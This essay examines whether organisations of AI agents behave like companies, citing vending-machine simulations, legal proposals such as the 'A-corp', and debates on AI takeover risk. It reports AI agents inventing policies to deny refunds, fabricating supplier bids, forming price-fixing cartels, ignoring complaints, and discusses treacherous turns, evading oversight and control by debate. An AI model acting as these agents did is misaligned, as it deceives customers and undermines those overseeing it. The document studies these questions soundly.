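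Eugene Soltes, who studies corporate misconduct at Harvard Business School, and his colleague Harper Jung had 20 commercial AI models each manage a simulated vending machine business for a year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes the experiment. The agents started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Soltes and Jung told them to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

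The agents negotiated well, and Soltes compares the best of them to a top business student. They also refused refunds by claiming defects were normal, and invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. When four agents shared a market and could email each other, three formed a cartel to fix prices. It collapsed after one member caught another undercutting the agreed price. Real cartels often end this way, since each member can gain by cheating the others.

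Soltes and Jung also charged agents for the computing power their reasoning used. The agents responded by thinking less about customers. According to their records, they weighed each refund request at first but later rejected most of them, often without reading them. Soltes argues that the agents were reproducing the short-sightedness and bias associated with people under similar constraints.

But this misconduct differs from what Shen and colleagues found. Some of the vending agents worked alone, so their misconduct didn't depend on dividing up tasks or losing objections between departments. Soltes describes it as deliberate, because the agents' written reasoning connected it to profit. So single agents are not a safe standard in general. They behaved better than teams when the harm was easy to see from the whole problem, but badly when their only goal was profit.

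More capable models don't necessarily behave better in this kind of business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a later version of the simulation, finishing the year with an average of $11,182, and that it fabricated bids from suppliers. No real customer or supplier lost anything, and an agent might be more careful with real money, though it might be less careful if the people who deployed it were pleased with the profits and didn't check how it made them.

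### Companies, or stories about companies?

AI models are trained on a lot of writing about businesses, including novels about ruthless executives and reports of price-fixing trials. When a model plays a financial controller or runs a shop, it may act like the people in those texts. If so, the experiments would be better evidence of how people write about companies than of how organisations of intelligent agents behave in general.

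There is some evidence that organisations of AI agents misbehave as companies do. One vending agent called a rival's price cut a "declaration of war", and a cartel named itself the Bay Street Triumvirate, though this language resembles fiction more than accounting. Strange Loop Canon attributes its team's failure to agents following their job descriptions too closely. Vaid suggests that models may have learned from human writing to conform to a group.

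Several results are hard to explain by imitation alone. Shen and colleagues had their single agent imagine the same set of roles, and it still behaved better than the organisation. Imagining a cost analyst isn't quite the same as being one in a separate conversation, but the comparison suggests that the separation matters. In the sepsis task, nothing about the coders' role suggested a ruthless company. All eight had the same plain role and differed only in which piece of the program they had to write.

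AI programs seem able to collude without learning about it from human writing. Fortune (2025) describes research by the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which trading programs in a simulated market began to collude. These programs learned by trial and error which trades were most profitable, without any text about cartels. If both they and language models keep prices high, the incentives probably explain much of the collusion.

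The safety lead's success can't settle the question, because it may have come from making somebody responsible for the whole program or from the model imitating a conscientious safety lead. A better test would change the agents' job titles but keep the division of work and information the same. One team could have a "finance director" and a "head of sales", another could have numbers for names, and a third could use titles from a charity or a research laboratory. If all three lost objections and ignored harm equally often, the cause would be how they divided work and information. If only the first team misbehaved, developers could fix much of the problem by choosing different titles.

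Even if organisations of AI agents closely resembled companies, their members would still differ from human employees. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models were far more likely than people to carry out someone else's fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* adds that, across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, people were also more willing to cheat when they could delegate the cheating to a machine.

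The study tested older models, and newer ones may refuse more. Still, it supports the retired claims manager's guess that her clerks would resist a dishonest order more than copies would.

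## Would the restraints on companies also restrain AI?

Companies are kept in check by employees who refuse dishonest orders, fines, the threat of prison for managers, and lenders who can stop lending. Whether these restraints would work on AI depends on whether the conditions behind them still hold. Some restraints depend on an organization having human members, some on there being a single body that a court can identify, and some on events moving slowly enough for outsiders to react.

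| Restraint | Needs human members? | Needs one identifiable body? | Needs slow action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and damages | No | Yes | Partly |
| Personal liability of managers | Yes | No | Partly |
| Rivals of similar strength | No | No | Yes |
| Dependence on staff and customers | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Need for capital | No | Yes | Partly |

### How the restraints work

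A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if:

chance of getting caught × fine > gain from the offence

Suppose a chemicals firm would save $10 million by dumping its waste, and has a one in four chance of getting caught. The fine has to exceed $40 million to deter it. But if the firm has only $15 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $3.75 million and dumping is still profitable. Because of limited liability, the owners don't have to pay the rest of the fine.

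This arithmetic can also apply to an AI organisation, because one that needs money for its goals has a reason to avoid fines. But the court has to know whom to fine, and the culprit must still exist and own something when the court rules, perhaps years later. A group of AI copies that did its damage in an afternoon and then shut down would escape the fine.

Personal liability can deter managers who wouldn't much mind a fine on their company. An American chief executive has to certify the company's accounts personally, and faces up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. A court could order the deletion of an AI manager but couldn't imprison it, and the AI might not mind either punishment. Human directors could still be punished, but often only for what they knew or should have known, and they would know less as they left more to AI. A legislature could make directors liable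 for the AI's decisions regardless of what they knew. They would then want to slow the AI down enough to check its decisions, and the company would lose much of the benefit of using AI.

Rivals restrain a company by suing it, exposing its faults and taking its customers. Competition could also work well as a restraint on AI if several developers stay roughly level, because AI can watch a competitor more closely than people can. It fails if one developer gets far ahead before the others can respond. It also works badly if the rivals all use copies of the same model and share its blind spots, or if they collude, as some of the vending-machine agents did.

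A company's staff can restrain it by refusing to work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies continued the work, so the staff restrained Google without stopping the project. An AI organisation with no human staff faces no such protest. It may still need customers, who can refuse to buy from it if they know what it has done and have another supplier.

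Whistleblowers can help even when everyone else in the company goes along with a crime. When a tip leads to large penalties, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays the person who sent it between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. A copy of an AI model has no use for the reward, but it might report wrongdoing anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time in the experiments on how cheating spreads. However, a company that doesn't want to be reported can choose a different model, which is much easier than finding ten thousand clerks who will all keep quiet. A tip also helps only if somebody believes it. The Philadelphia police website marked Claude's false tip about a murder as spam, and might have done the same with a true one.

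Investors and lenders question a company before they fund it, and they can do so again whenever it needs more money. The developers of the most advanced AI need enormous sums for computers, so this scrutiny currently restrains them strongly. It would have much less effect on an AI organisation that already earned enough to pay for its own computing. Investors also mostly try to prevent harm that would cost them money, which excludes much of the harm done to strangers.

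### Instructions that leave things out

Companies also learn from outside pressure about things that their owners never wrote down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why they have to. It starts from the economists' ideal of a complete contract, which would set an agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. For example, a shop's agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

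The reward functions that score an AI system's behaviour in training have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score highly by circling some targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a blunder.

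Their example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human porter on the same terms would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill this gap in her contract. They also help her judge when breaking the vase is justified, for example if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need.

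A company's instructions have gaps too, and the people around it help to fill them. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company's standing with users, advertisers, investors and staff. The software had no stake in this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers could include more of these wider consequences in an AI system's reward. They compare this to an old idea in economics, that an owner can align an agent's interests with those of the business by selling the business to the agent.

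But adding rewards can backfire when developers can measure only some of what matters. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults, because the garage can count repairs but can't easily check whether the car needed them. It may do better with a weaker bonus or none. Rewarding an AI system for closing insurance claims creates the same problem.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that outside penalties will transfer easily to AI, but they think an internal substitute might work. Developers would build AI that predicts what a community would condemn and counts this against an action, much as guilt works in people. Roughly the first half of this, the prediction, has been achieved since 2018. Language models can predict very well what people think about broken vases, but they don't always act on such predictions, as the team that recommended false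 news stories showed. Companies have the same problem when their code of conduct and bonus scheme conflict.

### What agency law expects of an agent

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and lawyers, and has filled gaps in their instructions for centuries. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies it to a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which products the agent may sell, which customers it may target, or how honest its advertising must be.

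A human agent in this position would have a duty to interpret the instruction reasonably, and sometimes to ask what the client meant. She would also have to tell the client about important facts and put the client's interests ahead of her own. She could usually pass work to a subagent only if she had reason to think the client agreed. An AI agent that starts fifty others to run the shop raises doubts about all of these duties.

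Kolt thinks the duties usefully describe what we should want from AI agents, but that the usual ways of enforcing them would work poorly on AI. Bonuses and fines assume that the agent cares about money. Developers could perhaps make an AI system care, but it would then have interests that compete with its client's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Monitoring is hard because people would have to check systems that work faster, and sometimes better, than they do. AI monitors could keep up, but they have weaknesses of their own. Dismissal and disgrace would do little to deter an agent that doesn't value its job or reputation.

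He also argues that incentives often target the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. This was truer of agents in early 2025 than of more recent ones. The vending-machine agents, for example, understood that customers wanted refunds but refused to pay them in order to save money.

Kolt also points out that AI agents are easier to monitor and test than human ones. Developers can make them record everything they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on a company's staff, such as presenting an agent with the same temptation a thousand times to see how often it gives in.

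Even a perfectly loyal agent can harm people other than its client. The online shop might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy from suppliers that pollute rivers, and its owner might be pleased with the results. The tobacco company likewise harms others while serving its shareholders faithfully. Kolt therefore wants AI agents to serve a wider range of interests than those of a single user, though he leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them, which companies haven't settled either.

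### A company run by AI

*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, is more hopeful about penalties. It proposes to make AI systems punishable by giving them something to lose. The proposed "A-corp" would have the same basic legal powers as an ordinary corporation, but AI systems would run it. If an insurer turned its claims department into an A-corp, it would work roughly like this:

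1. People own the A-corp, and they have to disclose that they do.
2. A senior AI manager holds a secret digital key. The law treats an action as the A-corp's only if it carries a certificate that derives from this key.
3. The manager gives other AI systems certificates with narrower powers. One might be able to read claims but not pay them, and another to pay up to $5,000 until Friday.
4. A garage or hospital that deals with the A-corp checks the certificate against a public register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a bank's website is genuine.
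5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the certificates back to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp can't blame a rogue copy, because the law doesn't recognise individual copies.

The owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could take their other property if, for instance, they had used the A-corp for fraud or given it too little money to cover its risks. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law should eventually require A-corps for AI agents that deal with the public. Customers could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car would have had no such choice.

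They also argue that A-corps would develop coherent goals without anyone designing them to. Almost any goal takes resources, and an AI system can't run without computing power. If the A-corp owns these resources, its manager has a strong reason to give wide powers only to AI systems that share its goals. If the manager chooses badly, a subordinate may spend the money on something else. A-corps that keep making this mistake run out of money and disappear, so the survivors tend to act as if they had a single set of goals. Because paying damages would use up resources needed for these goals, the A-corp should take care not to injure people, even if no AI system inside it cares about the law.

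This partly answers Kolt's objection. An AI system, like a charity, can respond to a fine without valuing money for its own sake. The vending-machine agents give the idea some support, because they changed their behaviour when the researchers charged them for computing power. But they saved money by reading fewer refund requests, so responding to costs doesn't always mean behaving better. To prevent this, damages would have to exceed what the agents saved by ignoring customers.

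The A-corp also needs enough property for the threat of damages to deter it. Like the chemicals firm, an A-corp with $15 million can lose no more than that, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary accidents, but it would help less against an AI manager whose goal ends on Friday, because that manager has no reason to care what a court takes from the company after that.

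Another difficulty, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept, is that the owners might take all the profits as dividends and close the A-corp if an AI manager's private goals differ from theirs. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AI systems a kind of salary, by letting them spend some of its resources on their own goals. This might work, but to keep their AI systems well behaved, the owners would be paying for projects they hadn't chosen.

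The argument about coherent goals is also only partly reassuring about safety. Human companies are safer partly because managers can't fill every post with people who share their aims. An A-corp that worked as intended would gradually exclude the members most likely to refuse an order or call a regulator. It would respond more reliably to fines than a human company does, but have fewer other restraints. Safety would then depend largely on whether courts set the right penalties and enough offenders were caught.

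### If the AI is only waiting

A misaligned AI system might behave well for years and turn on people once it became powerful enough. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and an A-corp could make it easier by giving the AI system a legal way to get rich. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that A-corps would make betrayal less likely in several ways:

- AI systems would gather resources through channels that the state can watch, and courts could confiscate what they had.
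- A lawful way to pursue their goals would make rebellion less attractive.
- Other A-corps would profit from the legal order and help to defend it.
- A-corps would develop tools for detecting disloyal subordinates, and people could use these tools on the A-corps.

Suppose an A-corp's lawful business will achieve 1% of what the A-corp could achieve by seizing control, and it loses everything if it tries to seize control and fails. It does better by staying loyal as long as its chance of success is below 1%. If its business grows tenfold, that threshold rises to 10%, but a richer A-corp presumably also has a better chance of success. Lawful wealth therefore makes people safer only if it raises the threshold faster than the chance of success.

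Much therefore depends on the AI system's goal. If the goal is to keep a warehouse stocked, lawful trade may achieve 99% of it, and rebellion would be foolish unless success were almost certain. But if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, lawful trade will always achieve far less than control of the whole planet would. So the reply works for AI systems with modest goals, but the main worry has always been about systems with ambitious ones.

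Confiscation has a similar weakness. Chesterman points out that legal sanctions depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. An AI system that plans to disobey will behave well until the state loses that ability, and until then nobody can distinguish it from a system that behaves well sincerely. Confiscation might still deter an impatient AI system, or one that misjudged its own strength.

Whether A-corps would defend the legal order depends on how different they are from each other. If most of them ran on copies of one model, the flaw that led one to rebel might lead the others to join it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest in another context that voters could require developers to vary their training, so that AI systems don't all have the same goals. That would help here too, if the training produced different goals and not just different writing styles.

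The detection tools look more promising, because people could use them long before any AI system was strong enough to rebel. But an AI manager that used these tools to find disloyal subordinates would also find those that might warn people about it.

### Who pays when the AI owns nothing?

Chesterman thinks legal personality for AI would let the people behind it escape blame. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a driverless car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Limited liability already tempts shareholders to take risks at other people's expense. Engineers could similarly build an AI system to act on its own and then cite its independence to deny responsibility.

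He also thinks new legal persons are unnecessary. Software already makes contracts, and the law attributes them to the software's user, just as it holds a writer responsible for a slip of the pen. He would rather have the law require traceable code from developers, strict duties of oversight, and financial security against possible harm. One option he describes would let AI systems act for people in limited areas such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name.

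The penniless car is a good argument against the electronic person but a weaker one against the A-corp, which has known owners and may have plenty of money. It applies fully only to an A-corp whose owners have put very little into it. Chesterman would accept company structures for AI systems if necessary, as long as any limits on liability were transparent and the rules for other companies applied, so on this point he and the A-corp's supporters are closer than their conclusions suggest.

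Scholars disagree about who can prevent harm by AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that penalizing only people won't prevent enough of it, because people use AI agents precisely to avoid supervising every decision. They compare this approach to a legal system in which Walmart has to pay when an employee commits murder, but the employee goes free. The comparison holds only if penalizing an AI system would affect it as prison affects a murderer, and nobody has shown this outside simulations.

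The certificates seem worth having whether or not AI systems respond to penalties, because they provide the traceability Chesterman wants. Limited liability is harder to justify. The owner of an A-corp may not be able to predict what its agents will do, but she decides whether to use them and how much power to give them. If strangers bear part of the cost of her mistakes, she will probably give the agents too much power.

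### When institutions stop needing people

All of these proposals assume that courts and legislatures will keep serving people. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this may not last. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, buying things and making laws. But institutions also serve people because they can't function without them. A company has to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

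If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions lose this second reason to look after people. Deliberate control may then weaken as well, because people won and kept many of their rights by being able to strike, quit or refuse to pay. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each company replaces some staff because its competitors are doing so, and the effects build on each other. For example, companies that earn more and employ fewer people can spend more on lobbying, while the people who might have opposed them have lost their bargaining power.

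Governments that live off oil are a rough precedent, since they can rely less on taxing their citizens, and many of them also answer to their citizens less. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample, since rich democracies spend heavily on them even though they do little paid work. They vote in large numbers, and most workers hope to become pensioners themselves. So institutions can keep serving people whose work they don't need, at least while those people have votes and allies who do work. Nobody knows whether this would still be true if hardly anyone worked.

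AI companies are among the first places to look for signs of this change. Suppose AI agents write 90% of the code at one company, and each engineer contributes 50 times as much code as before, mostly by directing and reviewing the agents' work. The company couldn't necessarily do without 90% of its engineers. Engineers who supervise so much work might even be harder to replace, which would give each of them more power to object.

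But employees can't object to what they haven't seen. If an engineer could just about read all the code she contributed before the agents arrived, and she reads no faster now, she can read only 2% of what she contributes with them. The agents can help her review the rest, but then she depends on the system she is supposed to be checking. A dishonest change that three colleagues would once have noticed might now pass without any person reading it. So the company can lose much of the protection that staff provide, even if it employs as many people as before.

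Shareholders could end up in a similar position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole draw between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the ability to get one's choice carried out). An A-corp's shareholders would have the formal authority to replace its AI manager, but they might never find a reason to if everything they knew about the business came from that manager.

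Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on wages, because an AI system may not work less when it keeps less of what it earns. People could also still vote to ban AI from critical sectors, or to let A-corps grow only once they had proved trustworthy.

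They are right that refusing to create A-corps wouldn't stop companies from replacing their staff. The political part of their answer is weaker because it assumes that votes will continue to influence governments, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A tax on AI profits or a limit on the growth of A-corps will therefore be easier to pass while companies and governments still need millions of workers than once they no longer do.

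The A-corp's certificates could also preserve some of the old dependence on people. The law could require that large payments, or changes to the rules for rejecting claims, carry a second certificate that only a human employee can issue. She could refuse, as some of the retired claims manager's clerks would have done. She would need enough time and information to understand what she was approving, so the insurer would work more slowly and have higher costs. Competitors without such a rule would undercut it, so the law would have to apply to all of them.

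## Does the record of corporations show that AI risk is overstated?

Rules that slow companies down are justified only if the danger from AI is serious, and the history of companies gives some reason to doubt that it is. People have lived for centuries alongside large organisations whose aims differ from everyone else's, and no company has wiped out humanity or taken permanent control of its future. Researchers call the chance of a catastrophe that large an existential risk.

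### An argument that proves too much

Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, a research group that tries to forecast the effects of advanced AI. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the usual case for catastrophe to three premises and then replaces "AI" with "corporation":

| Premise | About AI | About corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Any superhuman AI system will probably pursue goals | Any corporation will probably pursue goals |
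| Harm | Those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe | The same, since nobody knows how to specify what people want or make a corporation want it |
| Control | AI systems with bad goals could take control of the future, either suddenly or gradually | Corporations with bad goals could do so too, since they are far more capable than any one person |

Some of the supporting reasons apply to companies almost unchanged. An AI system whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that badly harm society. A company with the same single goal might do the same. Reasons that depend on how developers train AI don't apply to companies, but Grace doubts that the argument needs them.

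If the argument for AI risk worked for corporations, they should have destroyed us by now or be well on the way. Hardly anyone believes this, even among people who dislike corporations, so at least one step in the argument must be weaker than it looks.

Grace argues that people can live among superhuman agents with the wrong goals without especially bad results, because they already live among corporations. The risk from AI depends on how powerful the new agents will be, and the usual argument includes no estimate of that. She doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, who edit a newsletter on existential risk, she put the chance of doom from AI at about 7%.

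She also anticipates the reply that companies are safe for reasons that don't apply to AI. One is that they consist of people, who can rein them in. Companies also may not be smart enough to take over, or coherent enough to try. Grace accepts that any of these might be true, but says the argument about AI then has to include them. Two years later, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) still listed the missing explanation as an objection.

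### The argument with the missing conditions

With these conditions included, the argument looks something like this:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals coherently enough to take opportunities that a company would miss or pass up.
2. Some of those goals will be very bad for people if the systems achieve them.
3. The systems will be able to act without help from people who might refuse.
4. Alone or together, they will be capable enough to overcome everyone who opposes them, including other AI systems.
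5. So people will probably lose control of their future.

This version no longer applies to companies, which fail at least three of the four premises. Each claimed difference between AI and companies can then support a particular premise:

| Premise | Why companies fall short | What might make AI different |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent goals | Directors disagree and executives have private lives | Training on long tasks, and copies that share the same training |
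| Very harmful goals | Companies often want the wrong things, but have to please customers and staff | Nothing about speed, copying or intelligence, only what training produces |
| No need for people | People do the work | Software can act without staff, though it still needs electricity and repairs |
| Overwhelming ability | Rivals and governments are about as clever and as fast | Better thinking, greater speed, copying and better coordination |

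Most of the differences people argue about support the fourth premise but not the second, because thinking faster doesn't give a system worse goals. Someone could believe everything Dwarkesh Patel predicts about automated firms and still expect them to be harmless.

Grace thinks an AI system's goals might end up fairly close to ours. AI image generators learned what faces look like from examples, and they almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned human values from examples might be similarly accurate, and small errors might matter no more than the differences between people's values.

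Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that an AI's goals can differ from people's only slightly in ordinary cases but enormously in the rare cases that matter most. For example, if developers reward a system for results that look good to people, it may do excellent work until it finds a way to tamper with the sensors people rely on.

This is a good reply, but companies also behave well only while they are being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The cars harmed people's health, and regulators eventually caught the company. So for a goal that is wrong in this way to cause a catastrophe, the system must also be able to stop people from correcting it once they find out.

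The coherence premise is uncertain too. Grace imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They would study competitors and plan deliveries but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because such a person doesn't do that sort of thing. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue success in unforeseen ways, and they may prefer the same in AI. Jenner and Treutlein think this works for easy goals such as driving a car across town. But a system that reliably achieves a goal nobody has ever achieved must be finding routes that people haven't thought of, and many of these involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

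Stating the conditions separately also makes it harder to be certain of disaster. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is about 6%. That is close to Grace's estimate, which she reached by assigning a probability to each step. These calculations cover only one route to catastrophe, so the total risk could be higher.

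### Could a company ever become that powerful?

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace on Twitter that people can't be combined into a superintelligent company, but that if they could, he would want someone to give it human values first. He therefore accepts that the argument applies to companies in principle, and thinks they are safe only because adding people doesn't make them clever enough.

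This fits Miles's model, in which adding people to a group soon stops helping much. But adding copies of today's AI also has strongly diminishing returns, so Soares's answer depends less on adding copies than on each system becoming much better at thinking. Developers can make that improvement in AI systems, but companies can't make it in their employees.

Jenner and Treutlein argue that a company employs only a small part of humanity, and that its staff only partly share its aims. Even Walmart employs only about one person in 4,000. They see no clear way for a company to become more powerful than everyone else combined, but they expect developers to keep making AI more capable until some systems can disempower humanity.

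They expect this because people will always have harder goals to give AI. Some goals, such as preventing all disease, are hard in themselves. Others get harder through competition. If one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs better AI to have the same chance of winning, and then the first party needs better AI again. Eventually, they think, people will want AI to do things that are harder than overpowering humanity, and will build systems that can.

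By "superhuman", Grace meant somewhat more capable than the most capable person, and one such system plausibly couldn't defeat eight billion people. Jenner and Treutlein address a different question, because their argument requires only that some later system be dangerous, not the first superhuman one. Developers have kept making AI more capable since 2022, as Jenner and Treutlein predicted.

They agree that people won't knowingly build systems that cause disasters. But people may not notice that things are going wrong, or safety methods may work well up to some level of AI ability and then suddenly fail. Much depends on whether trial and error keeps working until AI can safely take over much of the safety research.

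A reader of one post on this question pointed out that the level of ability an AI system would need to overpower humanity can change. A system that could have taken over the world of 2022 might fail against a later world with better defences and AI systems of its own. Growing AI ability leads to disaster only if it grows faster than those defences.

The delay between a new model and its use in defence could matter a lot. Suppose the best models become twice as capable every four months. Defenders using year-old models would face attackers with eight times their ability, but cutting the delay to four months would reduce that to twice their ability. Companies have seldom had this kind of lead, because the people who investigate them are about as clever as the people who run them.

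### Would the other AI systems help us?

In her interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, Grace proposed estimating the danger by asking how much new thinking AI will add to the world, how much of that thinking will be directed at goals, and how much of that will be directed at goals people would rather avoid.

Suppose AI does a hundred times as much thinking as humanity, 20% of that thinking is directed at goals, and 5% of that 20% is directed at goals people would rather avoid. The harmful part would be only 1% of AI thinking, but it would equal all human thinking. Whether it could take over would depend mainly on the AI systems doing the other 99%, which might resist it, ignore it or join it.

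The reader who wrote about rising defences thought this was probably the real disagreement. He suggested that AI systems might work for people out of self-interest, since people own nearly everything and can pay them. He compared AI systems to soldiers. A trained soldier with a sword and shield was only a little stronger than a civilian, and a small crowd could beat him. Modern weapons make a soldier vastly stronger, but he still can't take over a country alone because the other soldiers have the same weapons. He would have to persuade many of them to join a coup, and people who break one promise have trouble trusting each other to keep another.

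The comparison also shows that a balance between soldiers protects civilians only if some of the soldiers are on their side. As the reader noted, the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers. They had help from local enemies of the Incas, but they also had steel, horses and guns that the Incas lacked.

In a discussion of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, one commenter argued that AI systems may cooperate in ways that people can't follow. Groups that are better at cooperating can keep agreements that look impossible to their victims. A tiger that attacks a child, for example, must be baffled when the whole tribe risks death to drive it off. Raiders who destroy one village may be just as baffled when thousands of farmers spend years preparing an army to punish them.

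The experiments so far support both sides. AI agents colluded in simulated markets, but one of their cartels collapsed, and copies of the same model have sabotaged each other. Price-fixing is also much easier than a coup, because each seller can see the others' prices and nobody has to take a great risk by acting first. Training AI systems to cooperate better might help them work with people or help them conspire, so it isn't clear whether such training would make people safer.

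One of the two authors agreed that their reply hadn't addressed this well. He expected AI systems to collude at some point, but he also worried that one system might improve so quickly that it outgrew everything meant to restrain it. Even if no AI system rebelled, people who owned the whole economy on paper might find it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* later argued.

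The reader wasn't sure that this last outcome would be worse than the present. Large companies already outwit people, and marketing had sometimes persuaded him to buy bad products, but he was still far better off than he would have been in the Stone Age. The reply was that the benefits might rise and then fall. A company that tries to sell more usually has to make something people want. For a system much better at persuasion, changing what people want might be easier, and more effort to sell would then make them worse off.

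The record of companies provides good evidence about the range in which selling harder still helps people. It provides much less evidence about the point where selling harder starts to make people worse off, though cigarettes suggest that some products have already passed it.

### Governments as a better comparison

Companies may also be the wrong comparison. Each year the American government spends about ten times Walmart's revenue, and it has an army. If the greatest danger from AI comes from the most powerful systems, we should compare them with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments.

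The record of governments is much worse. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people. Several governments have built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most of the world's large cities, and have come close to using them. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one.

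Petrov's case shows that people inside an organisation can prevent a disaster. But many thousands of people inside the Nazi state carried out the Holocaust. Human members seem to be a much better safeguard when the disaster would kill them too. A company with a terrible aim might therefore find more willing staff than the record of corporations suggests, if the staff would not be among the victims.

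Companies also look safe partly because governments limit their power. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, for example. When a company did have military power, it behaved more like a state. Around 1800 the East India Company had an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It had kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1770, which killed at least a million people.

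A commenter on the AI Impacts list thinks it is fairly obvious that some companies would be an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. He gives several examples of what they have done even with governments watching:

- Sellers of leaded petrol ignored signs that it was dangerous. One estimate is that Americans born in the late 1960s lost an average of 5.9 IQ points to lead.
- Exxon suppressed its own research on climate change.
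- IBM's German subsidiary supplied the machines for the Nazi census of 1939, which helped to identify people with Jewish ancestry.
- A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed 3,787 people and injured more than half a million.

These examples support the premise about bad goals, because they show that companies will accept enormous harm to others, but they don't show that any company could have ended humanity. The commenter said he couldn't put a meaningful number on that risk.

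A supporter of Grace's argument could point to governments instead of companies, since governments have not destroyed humanity either. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc similarly points out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, because each fears what the others could do to it. Deterrence requires roughly comparable power, and people might be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI system. The three also think that countries pose a serious risk of causing extinction over the next few thousand years.

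Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more hopeful starting point. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis answers that people partly control countries and large companies, which have superhuman abilities. But people do this only by using something equally powerful, as when the European Union regulates a social media company.

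He suggests doing the same with AI, for example by having two equally capable systems debate each other in front of a human judge. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting the judge to believe one. It might fail if the judge couldn't follow the debate, or if the systems gained more by agreeing with each other than by winning.

### What survival can tell us

The historical record might make companies look safer than they were, because nobody would be here to study it if a company had killed everyone.

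Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on how often people observe natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, systematically understate the frequency of those that leave no observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the absence of observers biases estimates in the way that survivorship bias does.

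An investor who studies only funds that are still trading will overestimate how well funds do, because the failed ones are left out. Humanity's survival differs from this ordinary survivorship bias because nobody picked our planet from a list of survivors.

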